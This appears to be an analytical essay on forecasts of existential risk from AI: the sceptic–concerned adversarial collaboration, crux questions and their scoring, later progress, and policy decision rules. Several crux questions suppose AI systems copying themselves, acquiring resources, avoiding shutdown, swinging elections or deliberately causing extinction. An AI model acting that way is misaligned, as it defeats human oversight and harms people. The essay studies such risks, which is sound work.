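The sceptics began by reading essays on why advanced AI might make this the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's position. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 meant to take about ten minutes each and four meant to take about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

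The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the ratio of the two groups' odds fell from 333 to 208, a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale.

Not all of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had put more weight on AI taking over without killing everyone, an outcome that many definitions of existential catastrophe include but this study's did not. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. One of the five noticed about a 50% chance that they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. An estimate should already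 allow for changes its holder expects, so this person concluded that theirs was too low and multiplied it by ten.

Small changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations. Of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The sceptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried sceptic's odds were therefore about 20,000 times those of the least worried sceptics, while the ratio between the two groups' medians was only 208. The sceptics' disagreement is easy to miss in percentage points, because their estimates all lie within 2 points of one another.

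### Two measures of a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to improve their own forecast. If *p* is their estimate of the risk now and *p′* is their estimate once they know the answer, then:

gain = *p′* × log(*p′* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p′*) × log((1 − *p′*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

The value of information is the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The expected improvement is the average of the gains from a yes and a no, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is.

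Someone might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Learning that AI will do this by 2030 would raise their risk estimate to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. The information gains, in base-10 logarithms, are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would provide a gain of 0.217, so the question about 2030 provides about 2% of that on average. This percentage was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

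The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. To measure the gap, add what each would gain by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a simple product:

disagreement = difference in probabilities × difference in log odds

On the question about models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two with the geometric mean of odds and used the result, 22%, as the weight.

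| | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.7 | 2.17 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.3 | 2.30 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 19.2 | 2.09 | 0.401 |
| Expected, with a 22% chance of a yes | 21.7 | 2.14 | 0.466 |
| Expected narrowing | 4.6% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

This pair had the median result for the question that most narrowed the gap between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues also give the narrowing as 1.2 percentage points, which is their 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 1.0 point.

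The result also depends on whose probability for the finding is right. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't coherently expect her own estimate to move in either direction and Blake's would barely move. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap narrows by 1.8 points. The expected convergence in percentage points therefore comes from Blake's belief that the alarming finding is unlikely, so Yael will probably be reassured.

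### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions, all about events by 2030. For comparison, the groups' initial median probabilities of existential catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event | Chance of it: sceptics | Chance of it: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
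| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

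The evaluation question, counting its quick and longer versions together, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven. The evaluation question's small expected effect partly reflects how unlikely the sceptics thought a positive finding was. By the group medians, such a finding would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten and leave the concerned group's at 25%, so the ratio of their odds would fall from 333 to 33. Blake was much harder to move than the median sceptic.

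Some answers would push the groups further apart. If the alignment researchers do not halve their estimates, which both groups thought more likely, the concerned participants would become more worried and most sceptics would not react. For the median pair, this question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. Six questions had no value to the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

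Participants judged each question separately, so the study can't show how several surprises together would affect the gap. Two or three alarming findings might well close far more than 5% of it, unless they were so closely linked that the later ones added little.

The wording of the strongest crux drew objections. One sceptic, under the alias James, pointed out that a model could pass in a weak sense, "Yes, but only barely", without harming anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found several of the definitions confusing and thought one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest, because moving a leading model off its specialised servers would take a team of human engineers. Concerned participants may also have pictured a model resisting a government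 that was trying to turn it off, while sceptics may have pictured a technical pass in a laboratory.

These conditional forecasts can be unstable. Participants also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The concerned participants' median was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer. When they had an hour, it was 17%, which is lower than their estimate without any disaster, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' median after the two disasters was 1.3%.

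The participants weren't good at predicting their own reactions. Most of the concerned group said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet within the same two months several of them cut their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. With 11 people on each side, many of the question rankings could easily be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants. The top few questions kept their ranks, but most of the sceptics' ranking below them was noise.

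### Closer agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about milder disasters and longer periods. It defined six bad outcomes: three kinds of extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the world's population, and two outcomes in which people survive but their average well-being is below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
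|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, about 65% of the gap disappears when the question covers all six outcomes instead of existential catastrophe alone. Another 27% disappears when the deadline moves from 2100 to the year 3023. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and put only 4% on the nine centuries after it. The sceptics gave 12% to the next century and 20% to the eight after that. (These are medians, so the sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%.)

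The two groups' totals are similar, but they expect different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people will use AI to make life miserable, for instance through a global surveillance state. Nobody has shown that they can forecast a thousand years ahead, and a careful person with very little idea of the answer may say 30% or 40%.

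Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. This contradicts a common picture of the sceptics as people who expect little from AI. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people can do, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also gave a median 20% chance that somebody will develop powerful AI this century but that it won't be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

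### Why they still disagreed

The collaboration provides fairly good evidence against the suggestion, made by readers of the tournament's results, that the superforecasters simply didn't know the arguments. In a closing survey, people on each side listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Soares made the same claim against Carlsmith's six premises. The sceptics may have understood each argument but overlooked that their opponents were treating survival as the outcome that needs explaining.

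Perhaps 2030 is too early for any question to matter much. The arithmetic partly supports this. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to any evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It provided about 9% as much information as knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen, compared with 2.4% for their best question about 2030.

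But waiting longer would not necessarily help, because the question about explosive growth was also expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Across both groups, ten people thought this growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that the AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous.

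Different expectations about the speed of change are a better-supported explanation. The groups' dates for AI taking over as the main force were 405 years apart, which fits with their closer agreement about the next thousand years. But speed can't fully explain the disagreement, since the groups agreed about powerful AI by 2100 and still differed enormously over whether it would want to kill people. The concerned participants thought that AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to remove humans or use up the resources humans need. The sceptics thought that such goals were a small part of a very large range of possible goals, and that violence has drawbacks even for a machine.

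Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups started with different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence. That may be true, but the study can't confirm it because it has no earlier baseline for measuring how each person interpreted the evidence. It does show that the groups had different priors about whom to trust. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if superforecasters became much more worried, but would not change if well-known alignment researchers became much less worried. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% in the latter case. People who disagree about how far to trust a source can respond very differently to what it reports, as the two viewers do in Jaynes's example.

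The remaining explanation concerns the burden of proof. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and described this as a difference in worldview. A commenter on the institute's summary proposed that it follows from the positions themselves, because a sceptic only has to point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while someone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain why it will happen. Another commenter agreed but thought this counted against the concerned group, because long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and the people making these ones have an incentive to believe that their work is the most important in the world. A third asked whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, the charge of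 special pleading would be stronger, but the study didn't test this because it covered no other subject.

### Looking for better questions

The collaboration may also have missed the questions that would have mattered most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this estimate. Events could depend on earlier ones, forming a branching tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

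Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then gave each event a probability and said how their estimate of extinction would change if the event did or did not happen. For comparison, they did the same for ten popular questions about AI from two public forecasting websites. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but only the 2030 difference was statistically significant.

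| Question | Source | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from part of a population, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| OpenAI succeeds in its plan to align superintelligence | Website | 0.28% |
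| A computer passes a strict Turing test | Website | 0.27% |

The definitions had to be specific. The answer to the second question is yes if, for example, AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

The questions from the interviews were nine times as informative as those from forecasting websites, but even the best question offered only about 6% of the information that knowing the outcome in advance would. The comparison also favours the interviews, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected those questions for what they reveal about extinction. The ranking came from only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical, and may not hold for people who are more worried. McCaslin and colleagues did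 find some sign of a difference, in that superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while experts cared more about advanced capabilities and alignment. The collaboration had found much the same.

The interviews suggest that public forecasting websites have concentrated on the wrong topics for this purpose. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set but only 7% of the questions on the websites, where the largest category was faster AI progress.

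### What the evidence since 2022 did

Several years of evidence have now shown that AI progressed faster than most forecasters on both sides expected. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up published in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. The guide gets some of the tournament's other figures wrong, so the exact number should be treated with caution, but an underestimate is consistent with the Olympiad forecasts.

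More recent forecasts were also too slow. Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, compared his own and others' predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
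| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. He chose which predictions to check, so they are not a random sample, and he found some exceptions. His own revenue forecast may turn out too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. These results bear on the dispute over the speed of change, because AI systems' abilities have advanced faster than either side expected, but the economy has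 so far changed about as slowly as the sceptics would predict.

One of the collaboration's cruxes has probably been met, although a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy must decide. It was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The sceptics had put the chance of meeting this crux at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%. By their 2023 forecasts, the result should hardly affect their views of the risk. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with such a result and 0.10% without it, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% with it and about 24% without it. Another crux, also a weak one, may be close to being met. It requires an AI to forecast more accurately than the median of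 ten superforecasters on 100 questions, and in July 2026 a model drew level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. The deadline for the strong crux, on AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, is the end of 2030.

Faster progress should move these estimates very little because the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% would multiply the risk by at most about 1.1, if nothing else changed. Earlier arrival could still raise the risk by leaving more dangerous years before 2100 and less time to prepare. But someone who expects AI to need centuries to displace humans would want evidence about how long displacement would take, and test scores in mathematics and programming provide very little of it.

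It is harder to tell whether estimates of the risk have converged since 2022, because researchers have seldom asked the same people the same question twice.

| Question | Earlier median | Later median | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, general wording | 5% (2022) | 5% (2023) | Separate rounds of AI researchers |
| All six of Carlsmith's premises | 0.3% (September 2022) | 1% (May 2023) | Superforecasters; membership changed |
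| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% (2022) | 5% (2026) | Two different panels of experts |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, sceptics | 0.10% (April 2023) | 0.12% (May 2023) | The same 11 people |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, concerned | 25% (April 2023) | 20% (May 2023) | The same 11 people |

The low estimates in the table rose and most of the high ones fell, but this is weak evidence of slow convergence. The largest fall, from 12% to 5%, is between panels with different members, and the figures from the same people cover only eight weeks. All the rows except the one with that fall end in 2023, before most of the progress that surprised forecasters. The AI researchers' median stayed at 5% through the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that the arrival of much better AI does not by itself change the typical estimate. Finding out whether it has changed the gap between low and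 high estimates would require asking the tournament's original participants the 2022 questions again.

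## What an unstable estimate can be used for

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can say which estimates are right. Some critics think governments should make those decisions without using the estimates.

### The case against using the figures in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in most detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to people forecasting existential risk or to companies using the forecasts. But they argue that a government has to justify its policies to the people whose freedom they restrict, and a probability alone doesn't help it do that.

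A forecaster could justify an estimate with past frequencies, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which group of past drivers they use, which is good enough for their purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor think the reference classes people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

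A good theory could also justify a numerical estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could use a forecaster's track record to detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score, another standard measure.

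This conclusion depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If a test included only events with a true chance near one in a million, about 300 independent questions would expose the habit. If 1% were the right figure, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 300 events happened. But such a test might cover unusual accidents and diseases, and doing well on it would not show that a forecaster is skilled at forecasting AI catastrophe.

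Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. They set aside reasons why the figures might be too low because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That argument is about who has to justify a policy and is not evidence that the risk is low.

In autumn 2026, Shendruk argued that averaging experts' guesses just turns many baseless numbers into one, and that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. Harford, writing the same autumn, doubted that even an accurate figure would help much. He retold a story about planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't considered that people would want that power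 in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of catastrophe still wouldn't know which kind to prepare for.

### Deciding without a number

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger replies that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. When a legislature holds hearings on extinction risk, its members are assuming that the risk is large enough to matter. If experts and forecasters publish figures, people can say whether they are more or less worried and explain why. He compares this to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. But he agrees with the critics that there is less evidence that such forecasts are useful than that weather forecasts are, and that a policymaker can do more with an analyst's account of the mechanisms than with a number from an anonymous crowd.

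Work by Karger's own institute gives his argument some support. Without explicit figures, nobody could have found that superforecasters nearly agreed with Carlsmith about very expensive AI failures but disagreed with him about whether people would recover from them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people hold forecasters accountable for what they say about AI progress, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios. Using both would meet part of Harford's objection.

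Refusing to give a number also doesn't remove the need to choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander, who helped build the interactive version of Carlsmith's model, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high as well.

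In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that they think would help whatever happens with AI, including protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more research on risks. People with very different estimates could support these. But they also cautiously recommend promoting competition and the open release of models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether competition and open release are worth promoting depends on how likely such an AI is, so Narayanan and Kapoor are also relying on a rough probability.

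### Break-even probabilities

An unstable estimate causes trouble only when the decision depends on where in its range the truth lies. A *break-even probability* is the level of risk at which a measure is exactly worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of the risk it removes × cost of the catastrophe)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a measure costing 1 unit would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without it is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. The table uses the estimates of Ruth (the sceptic) and Hugo (the concerned participant) to compare equally effective measures with different costs.

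| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Ruth, at 0.12% | Hugo, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
| 10 units | 1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 100 units | 10% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 300 units | 30% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Ruth would pay up to 1.2 units for the measure and Hugo up to 200. They disagree about any price in between, but they can agree to take the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without settling their dispute. The decision on the 100-unit measure can even depend on which average is used, because the AI researchers' median answer of 5% is below the break-even probability and their mean answer of 16.2% is above it.

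Comparing an estimate with a threshold also avoids arguments about whether the estimate sounds high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Whichever usage is right, 15% is high enough to justify the 100-unit measure.

The calculation assumes the measure's effect is known, which it rarely is. If a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, it cuts the risk by only 2% on average. The break-even probability for the 1-unit measure then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and Ruth would reject the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting who can build powerful AI could raise the risk, for instance because many applications would rely on the same few models and share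 their weaknesses.

It also needs an estimate of the risk without the measure, but published estimates usually include whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain the problem. If everyone is sure that we would deflect a large asteroid, the chance of being killed by one is close to zero, but we still need a way to deflect it. This reader doubted that anyone could define a baseline without precautions for AI, because companies work on making AI controllable as an ordinary part of making it useful.

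People may disagree about the cost of the catastrophe as much as about its probability. Counting everyone who might ever live could raise the cost from 10,000 units to 10 million. The 100-unit measure would then break even at a probability of 0.01%, and Ruth would support it too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that he exists. The formula also doesn't show who pays, whether the measure restricts people's freedom, or whether a government could reverse it after learning more. A measure's cost should include the benefits of AI that it delays, but these are very hard to estimate.

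### Reporting a set of probabilities

Suppose a minister takes advice from both Ruth and Hugo and has no reason to trust one over the other. The ordinary mean of their estimates is 10.06%, just enough to justify the 100-unit measure, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, far too low to justify it. The minister could instead keep the whole range from 0.12% to 20% without weighting any part of it more than the rest. This is *imprecise probability*, in which a set of probabilities represents a person's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

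The minister then needs a rule for making decisions when the committee disagrees. Suppose the options are to do nothing, take the 1-unit measure, or take a stricter one that costs 100 units and halves the risk. The table gives the expected cost of each, including the expected losses from catastrophe.

| Option | Expected cost if the risk is 0.12% | Expected cost if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
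| Do nothing | 12 | 2,000 |
| 1-unit measure, cuts the risk by a tenth | 11.8 | 1,801 |
| 100-unit measure, halves the risk | 106 | 1,100 |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules, including these four:

- *Maximality*: reject an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. The minister rejects doing nothing and keeps both measures.
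- *E-admissibility*: keep the options that are best for at least one probability in the set. The result here is the same.
- *Interval dominance*: reject an option only if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst. The minister keeps all three options.
- *Gamma-maximin*: choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. The minister takes the stricter measure.

The first two rules can also disagree. In Troffaes's example, a coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and a gambler must choose one of six bets. Interval dominance leaves five, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Gamma-maximin selects only one, a guaranteed payment of 2.35, although at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected value. Troffaes doesn't name a single correct rule. Gamma-maximin has the advantage of usually giving one answer, but in the minister's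 case it means listening only to Hugo. If a more worried adviser joined, the minister would have to follow that adviser instead.

The main objection to the more permissive rules is that a wide set of probabilities can leave every option open. *A note against the maximality rule* describes someone who thinks a pause in AI development has a 45% to 65% chance of reducing existential risk. Supporting a pause is best at 65%, but opposing it is best at 45%. Under maximality, this person may therefore support a pause, oppose it or do nothing, just as if they thought the odds were exactly even, although most of their range is above 50%.

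A very wide set of probabilities can also prevent learning. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 100%, it will still contain all of them after any ordinary piece of evidence, because some prior leads to each possible posterior. Rinard uses this in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* to argue against adopting such a set in response to a lack of evidence.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem with sequences of decisions. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One bet loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5, but a person with a wide set of probabilities may refuse each one. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. Others found a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum, though that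 rule gives odd results in other cases.

Defenders of imprecise probability reply that if the evidence doesn't favour either option, a theory of belief shouldn't imply that it does. That seems right, but the minister must still decide on other grounds, such as which policy is easier to reverse. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concedes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. The objection matters less when the whole set of probabilities lies on one side of a break-even probability. The range from 0.12% to 20% is wide, but maximality still rules out doing nothing.

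Lohn proposes a smaller change. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Whatever remains out of 100% is ignorance. One expert might answer 25% and 75%, and another 0.1% and 0.3%. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence, which gives both a probability of 25%, but the second expert is saying that almost nothing is known.

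Combining such answers brings back the problem of choosing an average. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Under one standard rule, their combined certainty is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but 4.2% if they represent evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn accepts that this variation is a serious shortcoming.

### What a published estimate should disclose

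Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure, rather than stop publishing. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends describing the knowledge behind an estimate and how strong that knowledge is. To test an estimate of AI catastrophe, other people need at least the seven items in the table, which uses an invented forecast as an example.

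| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Definition | AI kills more than 10% of people alive within five years, assuming companies carry out the safety work they have planned |
| Date | Made on December 1, 2026, for the period up to the end of 2050 |
| Prior | 2% at the start of 2023; evidence since then has tripled the odds |
| Structure | Three stages multiplied: developers build AI capable of this, they lose control of it, and nobody stops it in time |
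| Ranges | 60–95%, 10–50% and 5–40%, with every value in a range equally likely |
| Dependence between stages | The second and third stages rise and fall together; the first is independent of them |
| Method of averaging | The mean of the simulated results, about 6% |

Hubinger's "more than 10%" specified an event and a deadline but none of the other five items. When a forecast includes all seven, readers can check it and change the parts they disagree with. Tripling the odds of a 2% prior gives 5.8%, close to the simulation's 6.1%. A reader who thinks the stages are independent gets 5.2% instead of 6.1%. One who accepts the evidence but starts from a 0.2% prior gets 0.6%, so the prior affects this forecast far more than the dependence between the stages does.

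Combining the three ranges gives estimates from 0.3% to 19%. The 1-unit measure breaks even at 0.1%, below even the lowest estimate, so the forecaster can recommend it to anyone who accepts the ranges. The 100-unit measure that cuts the risk by a tenth breaks even at 10%. The forecaster's mean is too low to justify it, but a reader who favours the upper end of each range could reasonably support it.
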